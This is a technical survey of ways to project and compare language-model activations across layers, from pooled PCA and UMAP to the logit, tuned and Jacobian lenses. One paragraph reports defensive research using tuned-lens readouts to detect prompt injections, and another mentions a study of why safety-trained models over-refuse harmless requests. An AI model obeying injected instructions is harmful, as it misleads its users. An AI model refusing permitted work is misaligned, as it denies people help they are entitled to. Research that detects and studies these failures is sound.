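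The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* describes a toolkit that follows a word such as "current" through texts on physics, economics and geography, to see whether a language model separates its meanings. At the embedding layer, every occurrence has the same vector apart from the effect of its position. By the final layer, the occurrences have spread out according to context. The toolkit plots these two layers side by side, using one PCA fitted to both. According to the manual, the drawback is that neither layer appears at its own best resolution. If the means of the two layers are also far apart, the first axis will mainly separate the layers, which are already in different panels. The toolkit measures how well the meanings separate at the model's full width, so it doesn't rely on the plot as evidence.

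### Centring each layer

The usual remedy is to subtract each layer's own mean before the fit. In the two-layer example, both clouds then have the same centre, and the axes can capture differences between inputs. *DecodeShare* (2026) centres a language model's hidden states by task instead of by layer, then runs one PCA on the pooled states to find directions that the tasks share.

Centring removes any shift that all inputs share, but it can also make inputs that stayed still appear to move. Suppose 90 of 100 inputs belong to class A and 10 to class B, and a layer moves every A by 10 units while leaving every B in place. The mean moves by 9 units, so after centring, the As appear to move by only 1 unit and the Bs by 9 in the opposite direction. A viewer would conclude that the layer had acted on class B. With 50 inputs of each class, both would appear to move by 5 units, so the picture depends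 on the mix of inputs as well as on the network.

In a residual stream, the shift between layer means that centring removes is easy to report separately. The difference between two layers' means is the average of everything the network added between them, so its length can be given beside the centred maps.

### Vectors that grow with depth

In many transformers, the residual vector gets longer with depth, so late layers dominate a projection fitted to all layers together. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, studied why language models refuse harmless requests after safety training. Their tool, FlowLens, stacks the residual vectors from all prompts and layers, subtracts one overall mean and runs PCA. For three Llama models, the projected points formed smooth curves in order of depth. They interpret these curves as a structured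 trajectory that gives a stable basis for comparing models.

The same paper reports that the average vector length in Llama-3.2-1B grows from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31, a factor of about 102. The model has only 16 blocks, so the paper presumably counts attention and feed-forward steps as separate layers. If the growth is steady, vectors lengthen by about 16% per step, and the last 8 of the 32 positions account for about 91% of the total squared length, so the early layers have almost no effect on the choice of axes.

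Growth in vector length alone would also order the points by depth. If the model only multiplied every vector by 1.16 at each step, every prompt's trail would be a straight line running outwards. The ordering is therefore weak evidence that the layers reorganise the prompts in a structured way.

The FlowLens paper also describes its fit in two incompatible ways. In the formal definition, each row of the data table is one prompt at one layer. Elsewhere, each row joins all the layers of a prompt into one long vector, which would give a single point per prompt and no trajectory. The points in the published maps are coloured by layer, so the maps must come from the first version.

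Dividing each layer by the average length of its vectors gives all layers a similar influence on the fit. Scaling every vector to length 1 also removes differences in length between inputs within a layer. Both steps remove real growth in vector length across layers. This loss matters less in most current transformers, including GPT-2 and Llama, because they normalise the residual stream before each component reads it, so doubling a vector barely changes the component's input. Length still affects how easily later layers can change a vector's direction. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees.

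Some researchers rescale the finished projections instead. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies how a diffusion language model, which writes a text by refining all of it over many steps, keeps track of time. It projects the average activation vectors at successive times onto two PCA axes, then standardises the projections from all layers to mean 0 and variance 1. The layers then follow nearly the same parabola, to within about 0.1. This shows only that the curves are similar in shape, because standardising removes any difference in their width or height. The paper leaves open whether the layers encode time in the same way. When it compared the vectors themselves, layer 32 was largely independent of the others.

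### A few enormous vectors

Dividing every vector in a layer by the same number does not help if a few are far longer than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces the dominant first axis in the middle layers of language models to such vectors. At certain tokens, often the first in a text, a few coordinates take very large values, which cause later attention steps to focus on those tokens.

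A few tokens can determine the axis. Suppose one token in 100 lies at a distance from the others of 50 times their typical spread. By the formula above, these outlying tokens contribute 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25 times the variance of all the other tokens, and so account for 96% of the total variance.

In Pythia-160M, the first axis holds 9.8% of the variance at layer 0, 59% at layer 2 and about 93% at layers 3 to 5. This share falls to 45% at layer 10 and 6.0% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it stays near 5% or below at every layer, so training produced the effect. A pooled PCA would take its first axis from the middle layers, so the early layers, which vary little in that direction, would look like tight clusters.

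The simplest repair is to drop the first token of every text. It works in some models and fails in others, as these shares of variance on the first axis of a middle layer show:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a marker that opens the text | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without that marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
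| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

When enormous vectors also occur later in a text, removing tokens whose vectors exceed a length limit can work better. In Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors exceeded five times the median length cut the first axis's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. The limit has to suit the layer. At layer 30, a limit of five times the median reduced the share from 75% to 7.9%, but a limit of 20 times the median removed almost no tokens and left the share at 75%. A token that exceeds the limit at one layer should be removed from every layer's map, or its path across the layers will have gaps. This means the maps leave out some tokens that the model uses.

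Scaling every vector to length 1 also limits the influence of these tokens, since no vector can then be longer than another. Their vectors still point in an unusual direction and may appear as a small separate group.

### A layer that uses few directions

A layer can also dominate a common map because it puts nearly all its variance on one direction, without any outliers. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, measured this in scGPT, a 12-layer transformer for gene-activity data in which each token is a gene. The measure is the effective rank,

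$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of a layer's variance along its $k$-th PCA direction. If 50 directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 50, and if one direction has everything, it is 1. In scGPT it fell from 23.6 at layer 0 to 1.6 at layer 11, while the leading direction's share rose from 53.7% to 93.4%.

These figures probably exaggerate the collapse, because only 2,039 of the 4,803 gene positions behind them are used. The rest have a zero vector at every layer. If the average vector of the used genes has length $m$, the gap between used and unused positions adds a variance of 0.42 × 0.58 × $m^2$, or about 0.24$m^2$, which is unrelated to differences between genes. For 195 named genes, all of them in use, the leading direction's share still rose from 19% to 77%, so the concentration is real.

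Such a layer can make a common map misleading. For example, suppose layer A spreads a total variance of 50 evenly over 50 directions, while layer B has the same total but puts 93.4% of it on one of them. With both layers centred, the pooled variance along B's leading direction is (1 + 46.7)/2, or about 24, compared with about 0.5 in every other direction, so B's leading direction becomes the first axis of the map. Layer A appears as a round blob with a standard deviation of 1 along both axes, while layer B appears as a streak with a standard deviation of 6.8 horizontally and 0.26 vertically. A viewer would think that the inputs had spread out, although the total variance is the same in both layers. Standardising the two map axes for each layer would make B look as round as A, hiding the concentration of B's variance in one direction.

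In scGPT, the common first axis would at least have a fairly consistent meaning. The order of the genes along the leading direction changes little from one layer to the next (average rank correlation 0.929), and at layer 11 it runs from genes for secreted proteins to genes for proteins that stay inside the cell. But much of the biological information is in other directions. Kendiukhov used the second to seventh directions to distinguish genes that regulate others from the genes they regulate, with an average score of 0.744, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A two-axis map would leave out at least five of those six directions.

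### Pooled PCA maps of GPT-2 and LLaMa

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a study from November 2025, combines several of these remedies. It covers LLaMa-7B and a model labeled GPT-2 Large. That model is listed with 12 blocks, which matches the smallest GPT-2, while GPT-2 Large has 36. The texts are passages from books published before 1919, with 128 passages of 1024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 of 2048 tokens for LLaMa.

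For its maps of the layers, the study drops the first token of each passage, scales every vector to length 1, and fits one PCA to all layers. It scales the vectors because the long ones in later layers would otherwise outweigh all other variation. It does not centre the data. Uncentred PCA maximises the mean squared distance from the origin, so an offset shared by all points counts as much as their differences. If the two layer means in the earlier example lay at 20 and 30 along some direction, that direction would score 25² + 26 = 651, instead of 26 with centring. The first axis may therefore mostly show what all the vectors have in common.

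The resulting maps show a clear progression from layer to layer in both models. To avoid clutter, they plot only averages over either the passages or the token positions. Averaging 128 independent passages shrinks random differences by a factor of about 11, so layers whose individual vectors overlap can look separate. The progression describes the average vector at each layer, and individual tokens may follow it much less closely.

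Each block adds two kinds of output to the residual stream, one from an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and one from a feed-forward component (MLP), which processes each token separately. The study's main finding is that these two kinds of output occupy different regions of the map in the middle blocks. This happens whether or not the outputs are scaled to length 1, so differences in length do not explain the gap. A constant difference between the average attention output and the average MLP output would be enough to produce it, just as the shift of 10 did in the two-layer example. The maps do not show whether the two kinds of output also vary in different directions. Centring each kind separately would test that.

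### t-SNE and UMAP on pooled layers

Pooled t-SNE and UMAP draw all layers in one picture, but the layers don't necessarily line up. Suppose each layer's points lie far from those of the other layers because the vectors shift or grow longer between layers. The similarities $p_{ij}$ between points of different layers are then nearly zero, and the map breaks up into one island per layer. Rotating one island leaves all distances within it unchanged and hardly affects the loss, so the islands can have arbitrary orientations, as maps from separate runs do.

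The opposite problem arises when the layers differ little. Each input's nearest neighbours are its own copies at other layers. With 12 layers and a perplexity of 30, copies of the same input could fill 11 of the 30 neighbour places. Every other input also has 12 copies, so only two other inputs might fill the remaining 19. The map would show continuous trails but very little about which inputs are alike. The perplexity would have to rise to about 370 to include 30 other inputs at all 12 layers. Pooling also takes more computation, since 2000 inputs at 12 layers give 24,000 points and 288 million pairs, compared with 24 million pairs for 12 separate maps.

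Vernier and colleagues conclude that pooling does not seem to work well with t-SNE and UMAP. One exception came when they mapped the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier over 30 epochs. Pooled UMAP was one of only four methods out of 13 whose trails ended in separate clusters, as they expected for a trained network. The trails from pooled PCA and pooled t-SNE did not.

To save computation, one can fit the map to a sample of the points and then place the rest on it. Vernier and colleagues note that the difficulty is choosing a sample that represents the whole sequence. The November 2025 study fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen attention and MLP outputs from the middle blocks, then placed a different 500,000 on the map. It measured distance by the angle between vectors, so their length had no effect. Attention and MLP outputs still occupied separate regions in every repeated run,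 even though the map did not average over passages. Averaging therefore probably did not produce the separation in the PCA maps.

The UMAP maps of GPT-2 were very stable, but in some runs on LLaMa a few distant outliers squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 points instead of 100,000 almost always produced extreme outliers, and a day of adjusting the settings did not remove them.

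The researchers looked for one map's outliers in 15 of the passages and found them in two. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors, an MLP output at a full stop. The other had 137, all from the attention component of block 19 and nearly all at a vertical-bar character. The full-stop vector was almost at right angles to one of the vertical-bar vectors (their cosine was about 0.08), but the map put them in practically the same place, so a viewer would have taken them for near-identical vectors from neighbouring blocks.

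### A map fitted to layer 0

A reference-layer projection avoids the compromise between layers by taking its axes from only one of them. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (June 2026), Pandey, Singh and Mahdid use layer 0, the embeddings that enter the first transformer block. They follow 150 short prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, usually averaging a prompt's token vectors at each layer. They fit a 50-component PCA to the layer-0 vectors and a UMAP to the PCA output, then apply both to every later layer without refitting. They call this a global reduction, although the later layers have no influence on the map.

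Fixed PCA axes prevent the false movement that refitting causes, but they show only the part of each movement that lies along them. The paper's claim that the fixed coordinates ensure that the paths "reflect actual distances in the original space" is therefore only partly true of the PCA. If a vector moves 3 units along the map's directions and 4 units perpendicular to them, the real distance is 5, but the map shows 3. If it moves only in a direction along which the prompts' vectors did not vary at layer 0, the map may show no movement.

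A fixed projection can lose most of a movement's length. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so the 50 components keep on average 50/768, or 6.5%, of the squared length of a movement in a random direction, which is about 26% of its length. They keep about 16% of the length for TinyLlama, with 2048 dimensions, and about 18% for Qwen2.5, with 1536. A plot of only two components from GPT-2 would keep 5%. Movements in real models are not random, and some will lie along the layer-0 directions, but the calculation shows that a fixed map guarantees little about distance.

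Analysts often want to see directions that first appear after layer 0. One group of prompts in the study uses ambiguous words, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" as a place for money. The token "bank" starts with the same embedding in both sentences, apart from its position, so its layer-0 vectors contain no direction that separates the two meanings. The model has to create that direction in later layers, so a projection fitted to the token's layer-0 vectors may not capture it.

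The claim about distances doesn't hold for UMAP. UMAP places a new vector by finding its nearest neighbours among the fitted vectors and putting it close to their positions on the map. It adapts its scale to each new vector, so even one that lies 100 times as far away as any fitted vector still lands near some of them. Residual vectors usually grow with depth, so this could happen to most vectors from later layers.

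In Pandey and colleagues' maps, prompts about animals start scattered at layer 0 and end up close together in the final layers. A PCA of layer 0 picks the directions in which the prompts differ most at that layer, so layer 0 looks as spread out as possible. Later layers can cancel those differences and create larger ones in other directions, in which case the points would draw together on the map while the vectors moved apart. Pandey and colleagues base their conclusion about convergence on measurements in the full space, so it doesn't depend on the maps.

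Averaging over tokens adds another complication because the average includes the first token, whose vector in GPT-2's middle layers is far longer than the others. Part of each prompt's path may therefore be a large movement away and back that all prompts share. This movement would be larger for shorter prompts, because the first token has more weight in their average.

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) tested how well 8 to 64 PCA directions from one layer of a 12-layer model predict the activations of later layers, compared with a different set of directions. The advantage of PCA fell from 0.48 one layer later to 0.12 nine layers later, and it shrank steadily from every starting layer. The test did not involve two-dimensional maps, and the paper does not claim that the alternative directions are better, but the results suggest that a reference-layer map is most useful for nearby layers. Henry's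 measurements of concept directions, described earlier, also suggest this. Where the cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a stretch of layers is 0.285, an axis fixed at the start would show only 28.5% of the separation at the end.

A map fitted to the last layer shows when the final distinctions between inputs emerge, but it hides distinctions that early layers make and later layers discard. Fitting one map to the first layer and another to the last, then drawing every layer on both, would show some of what either map misses. A distinction that exists only in the middle layers could still be missing from both.

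With any linear map, the analyst can check how much of each layer is visible by calculating the share of its variance along the two axes. In the example above, the common map keeps 93.5% of layer B's variance but only 4% of layer A's, so an apparent lack of structure in A would be very weak evidence that A has none.

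## Can layers be put into common coordinates before they are projected?

A fixed projection treats a direction as if it meant the same thing at every layer, which is often wrong. Researchers can instead work out how each layer's space relates to the next and adjust the projection to match. They can derive this relation from the network's weights or train a map between the layers.

### A projection that keeps turning

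In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger take the relation from the weights. They display the activations with the Grand Tour, a linear projection that dates from 1985 and never settles on one view. It slowly rotates the points in their full space and draws two coordinates of the result, so a patient viewer eventually sees the cloud from every side. At any moment the map is

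$$y_i = x_i\,G$$

where $G$ is a two-column matrix like the $W$ of a fixed projection, except that it changes smoothly with time.

Li and colleagues preferred this to PCA for the ten outputs of an image classifier. The outputs vary by similar amounts in many directions, so each of the first two PCA axes captures only slightly more of the variation than the third. Plotting every pair of neurons would take 45 plots for ten outputs and 499,500 for a layer of 1000 neurons.

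A viewer can also stop the rotation and drag the axes. Each axis in the output layer represents one class, and its end marks where an input would land if the network assigned it to that class with full confidence. An input split evenly between two classes lands halfway between their ends. For the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, Li and colleagues arranged the axes for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots as a triangle. Most of the points lay near its edges, so the network usually divided its confidence between two kinds of shoe. The points for pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, so the network confused all three. In a t-SNE map, the three kinds of shoe appeared as separate clusters, and the confusion between them was not visible.

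### Taking the rotation out of the weights

An animation on fixed axes exaggerates the earlier example of a layer that only reverses the sign of two activations. If each point moves in a straight line from $x$ to $-x$, its position at time $t$, between 0 and 1, is

$$(1-t)\,x + t\,(-x) = (1-2t)\,x$$

A point at (3, 1) moves through (1.5, 0.5), reaches the origin halfway and ends at (−3, −1). Every other point reaches the origin at the same moment, so the cloud seems to shrink to a point and grow back, although the layer has only rotated it.

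Li and colleagues remove such rotations with the singular value decomposition, the factorisation that also gives the best Procrustes rotation. If a layer multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a weight matrix $A$, then

$$xA = x\,U\Sigma V^\top$$

where $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections and $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks each axis separately. The Grand Tour rotates the data anyway, so it can absorb both rotations:

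1. Draw the layer's input as $xU$ instead of $x$.
2. Multiply the layer's output by $V$, which cancels $V^\top$ and leaves $xU\Sigma$.
3. Use the same $G$ for both, so that $xUG$ changes into $xU\Sigma G$.

For the sign reversal, $U$ and $\Sigma$ are identity matrices and $V^\top$ reverses the signs, so the two pictures are identical. Another layer might send (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0). On fixed axes, both points rotate by a quarter turn. In the aligned view, the first moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the second from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), which shows that the layer doubles lengths along one direction and halves them along the other.

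Arbitrary signs, a problem with separate PCA maps, do no harm here. If the software flips a column of $U$, it must also flip the matching column of $V$, so both pictures flip together.

The same step links a chain of layers. If the two columns of $P$ give the view of one layer's activations, then $VU^\top P$ gives the matching view after the next weight matrix. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, acts on each neuron separately, so the same view can be used before and after it. Choosing a view at any layer therefore determines the view at all the others.

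The layers may also have different widths, because $\Sigma$ can be rectangular. For example, a map from 1000 neurons to 10 preserves at most ten directions and sends the rest to zero.

Li and colleagues used this to trace a view of the output back through the layers of the Fashion-MNIST network. At the output, the view shows the three kinds of shoe separated, as a group, from all other clothes. Using 500 images, they found the same separation as early as layer 5. This is fairly strong evidence, because a gap in a linear view is also a gap in the full space, and the view came from the output. Searching layer 5 for any direction that separates the shoes would be much weaker evidence, because in a layer of 500 or more neurons, such a search almost always succeeds with 500 images, even if the labels are random. But the separation may begin before layer 5, along directions that this view leaves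 out.

### How much do rotations matter?

Li and colleagues do not test their premise that rotations matter less than the other steps. The premise holds exactly when one weight matrix directly follows another, because the second can undo any rotation by the first. It is less reliable when there is a ReLU between them, because the rotation affects which values are negative, and the ReLU sets those to zero.

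The sign reversal is an extreme case. If the layer's input comes from a ReLU, reversing the signs makes every activation negative or zero. A second ReLU then sets them all to zero, so the network loses all information about its input. A layer that kept the signs unchanged would lose nothing. The aligned views of the two layers look the same until the second ReLU, where the points from the sign-reversing layer collapse to a single point and the others don't move. The views show the step where the information is lost, but not that the sign reversal caused the loss.

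The alignment also needs a single weight matrix between one layer and the next, which excludes most current language models. A transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, which is a form of branching, and its attention mixes in other tokens by amounts that depend on the text. Li and colleagues say that their method can draw each branch of a branching network, but that combining the branches needs more research.

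Convolutional layers are linear, and Li and colleagues aligned them by writing out the full matrix, but this is only practical for small images. A layer with 64 channels of 56 × 56 values has 200,704 activations, so a matrix from one such layer to another would have about 40 billion entries. Li and colleagues point to a faster way to compute the decomposition for convolutions without writing out the matrix.

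### Reading every layer as a prediction

A language model offers another common space, its output vocabulary. The model's last step turns the final residual vector into a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist applied this last step to the vectors of earlier layers. The result is the **logit lens**:

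$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{(l)}) = \mathrm{norm}(x^{(l)})\,W_U$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix, which has one column per token. In the largest GPT-2, it turns 1600 numbers into 50,257 scores. The true output would be

$$\mathrm{norm}\big(x^{(l)} + f_{l+1} + \dots + f_L\big)\,W_U$$

where $f_{l+1}$ to $f_L$ are the updates that the remaining layers still have to add. The logit lens sets all of these to zero.

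Apart from the normalisation, this is a fixed linear projection like those of the previous section, with the advantage that its axes have names. An analyst could plot the score for "positive" against the score for "negative" at every layer, and the axes would keep the same intended meaning throughout.

In GPT-2, the readouts usually start as nonsense or shallow guesses and approach the final prediction gradually. After the words "model with 175", the top guess at some middle layers was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, while the actual text continued with "billion". The readout right after the first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input token, which suggested that the model discards its input immediately.

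The post later qualified that conclusion, which had relied on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure that is not a true distance. When nostalgebraist instead ranked the input token among all 50,257 tokens, its rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, so the early layers had kept more information about it than the first plots suggested.

The post also explains why the logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. If each layer rotated the vector before doing anything else, the model would compute the same predictions, but the readouts from its middle layers would make no sense. According to nostalgebraist, transformers tend not to do this because each layer only adds to the stream, which makes it easier to keep the same coordinates. The usual penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

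### When the coordinates change with depth

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens relies on the assumption that a layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. If layer 10 stores "Paris" at right angles to the output direction for "Paris", the lens gives "Paris" a score of zero. If the direction at layer 10 is close to the output direction for an unrelated word, the lens shows that word instead.

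A constant shift also distorts the lens's output. Suppose the later layers always add a vector that raises the score for "the" by 5. The lens leaves this out, so at every earlier layer it understates the odds of "the" by a factor of about 148. It would then show "the" becoming more likely with depth, whatever the text is about.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report that both faults occur in practice. They measured the constant fault by averaging the predicted probabilities over many positions in a text, separately for the lens and the real output, and computing the divergence between the two averages. This divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large. Before layer 21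 of GPT-Neo, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for their example text. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

Belrose and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of activations at different layers of Pythia 12B. Layer 4 introduces two dimensions with enormous variance, which dominate the comparison. When these are excluded, the matrices become steadily less similar as the distance between layers grows. The final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses, often differs sharply from the layers before it.

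### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the **tuned lens**, translates each layer into the final layer's coordinates before reading it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x^{(l)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{(l)}A_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_l$ can rotate and stretch the space. Each layer has its own pair. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise

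$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}})\big]$$

the average divergence between the model's real prediction and the lens's. The translator starts out doing nothing and then takes 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens and predicts the next token better at every depth Belrose and colleagues tested. It also works on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A translator trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss was larger where the two layers' covariances differed more (rank correlation −0.78), which supports the idea that the translators correct for a change of coordinates.

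They then tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. For layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then repeatedly searched for the next most influential direction at right angles to those already found. They removed each direction from the model's own activations and measured the effect on its final prediction. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the lens's output also influenced the model's. This rules out the possibility that the lens relies on information the model doesn't use. However, later layers may use the same directions to compute the lens's prediction, so the result doesn't show that layer 18 has already reached it.

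Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of readouts to detect prompt injections, hidden instructions that make a model give wrong answers. The tuned lens separated normal from tampered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and it did better than the logit lens on most tasks. However, a detector that used only one middle layer did as well as the tuned lens or better on most of them, so comparing across layers added little here.

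The same idea could connect the layers of an ordinary classifier, because $A_l$ need not be square: a translator can map 3136 neurons to 512. Earlier researchers trained a complete classifier on each layer of image networks. Belrose and colleagues avoid this because a new output matrix takes longer to train and often predicts worse.

### Does the trained map reveal early predictions or supply them?

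Every translator is trained to match the final output, so the translated layers look as alike as their activations allow. An alignment penalty has a similar effect on maps and carries a similar risk. With translators, a distinction that the network doesn't make until layer 30 may appear at layer 10 because the translator has learned to predict it.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) faced this question in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which applied the tuned lens to four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with only 33% of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses. The paper concludes that early layers produce guesses based on word frequency, which later layers refine. With the logit lens, by contrast, rare tokens dominate the early layers.

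They ran two checks for bias in the tuned lens. First, they found that the average probability it gives each token closely matches the average in the final output. A lens that ignored its input and always returned the average output would also pass this check. Second, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1000, and "the" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. This is better evidence against bias, but it isn't decisive, because the output directions of common words may be similar, in which case a shift that favours "a" and "of" also favours "the".

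Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a simpler source for the early guesses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the matrix $A_l$ has almost no effect, and when they removed the constant $b_l$, the tuned lens gave almost the same readouts as the logit lens. The tuned lens's readouts in those layers therefore look more sensible because of $b_l$, which is the same for every text, and not because of the activations. The activation vector still passes through the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues go slightly too far when they infer that the lens ignores the input.

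The two studies used different models, so the finding about Claude may not hold for Pythia. Still, a frequent word at an early layer is weak evidence that the network itself has made a prediction, because a trained lens should also return frequent words when the layer contains little information the lens can use.

The evidence for the middle layers is better. Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and found that the valid options, such as A to D, rose to the top of the readout about halfway through, but the models seemed to choose between them only later. To test this without the lens, they took the activation from a question about sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it beyond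 a certain layer. The tuned lens put this change at about the right depth in three of the four models. It failed in Llama3-8B, partly because words outside the list of options, such as "neutral", ranked among the top guesses.

### Following small changes instead of predicting the output

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different translator, the **Jacobian lens**. It asks how a small change in a layer's vector would change the final vector. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian, and the lens uses its average over about a thousand texts:

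$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial x^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(x^{(l)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,x^{(l)})\big)$$

This formula treats vectors as columns. The average covers the token at position $t$ and all later positions $t'$, so the lens also picks up words the model might write later. When $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this lens is the same as the logit lens.

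*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, explains why the Jacobian differs from a map fitted to data. Suppose a question is about the colour of the fourth planet. At a middle layer, the strength of "Mars" is 1 for this question and 0 for others. A later layer adds "red" at full strength if "Mars" exceeds 0.6, and nothing if it is below 0.4. A line fitted to the two observed cases has a slope of 1, so the fitted map includes the later layer's computation and produces "red" wherever "Mars" is present. But a tiny change in the strength of "Mars" around 0 or 1 has no effect on "red", so the Jacobian leaves out "red" and passes on only "Mars".

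The lenses behave much like this on a real question of the same kind. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% depth onward. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments below 58% depth. A map in tuned-lens coordinates would therefore separate questions by their answers well before the other lenses show them.

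Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the question nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on every set, and the tuned lens did worst overall. On two sets the tuned lens found almost nothing. It is trained to predict the next token, which in those sets was only a full stop or a line break. When they scored the lenses on agreement with the model's next-token prediction, the order reversed, and the tuned lens was best at every depth.

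Other evaluations find smaller differences. In a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the review reports that the results for translation and spelling mistakes replicated but those for poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because the model is weaker or the experimenters made errors. It also notes that a version of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current token only slightly outperforms the logit lens on the main tests. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from including future words rather than correcting the coordinates. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that the language model Minerva-7B represents but does not say. In its four depth bands, the Jacobian lens found them in 14, 23, 25 and 17 prompts, and the logit lens in 12, 20, 21 and 15.

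Training a translator does not always change the result. In an exploratory check on 100 yes-or-no questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens and saw no significant effect on its findings. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained a restricted tuned lens that can rescale each coordinate but cannot rotate the space, and this made the readouts slightly worse in four of six models. That is consistent with coordinates mostly rotating between layers, since rescaling would then help little, but the differences were small and the study trained its lens on squared error instead of the usual divergence.

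Vocabulary coordinates also leave out much of each activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation by a combination of at most about 25 word directions from the Jacobian lens, and these combinations accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer. Two inputs can therefore look alike in their most prominent word directions and still differ in most of their activations. The readouts from the first third of the model were mostly noise.

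### One dictionary for several layers

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn common coordinates from the activations without using the output. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a version that applies a separate weight matrix to each layer and combines the results into one list of feature strengths per input. A second set of matrices reconstructs every layer from that list. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so that each feature ideally stands for one recognisable pattern. A feature has its own direction at each layer and remains the same feature even if that direction changes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this helps to distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify. But an input has only one strength per feature across all layers, so a map of the strengths would show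 it as a single point, without a path through the layers. Multiplying each strength by the length of the feature's direction at each layer could show change with depth, but those lengths are the same for every input. *fmxcoders* (2026) points out that the standard design also doesn't link a feature's directions at neighbouring layers. Its alternative builds them from a small set of shared components and hides random layers during training, which encourages features to spread over several layers.

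## How should movement across layers be drawn?

Most of the methods so far end with a list of positions. For 2000 inputs and four layers, that means 8000 points on a plane. The reader still has to see which point at layer 3 belongs with which point at layer 2, and a drawing can give a wrong impression of that link even when every position is right. The common displays differ in what a reader can recover from them:

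| Display | Easy to see | Hard or impossible to see |
|---|---|---|
| One map per layer, side by side | Clusters and neighbours at each layer | Where a particular input went |
| Animation | Groups that move together | Any point the viewer was not watching |
| Trails | One input's whole path | Which inputs were together at the same layer |
| Bundled trails | The main routes between clusters | Exact paths, and sometimes who went where |
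| Vector field | The average direction in each region | Opposite movements, and the layer where a movement happened |

### Side-by-side maps or animation?

Side-by-side maps show just the projections, so they can't introduce false paths. But colour only lets a reader match classes between maps. With 2000 images of ten digits, about 200 points share each colour, so a reader cannot find a particular 7 on the next map unless the software highlights it.

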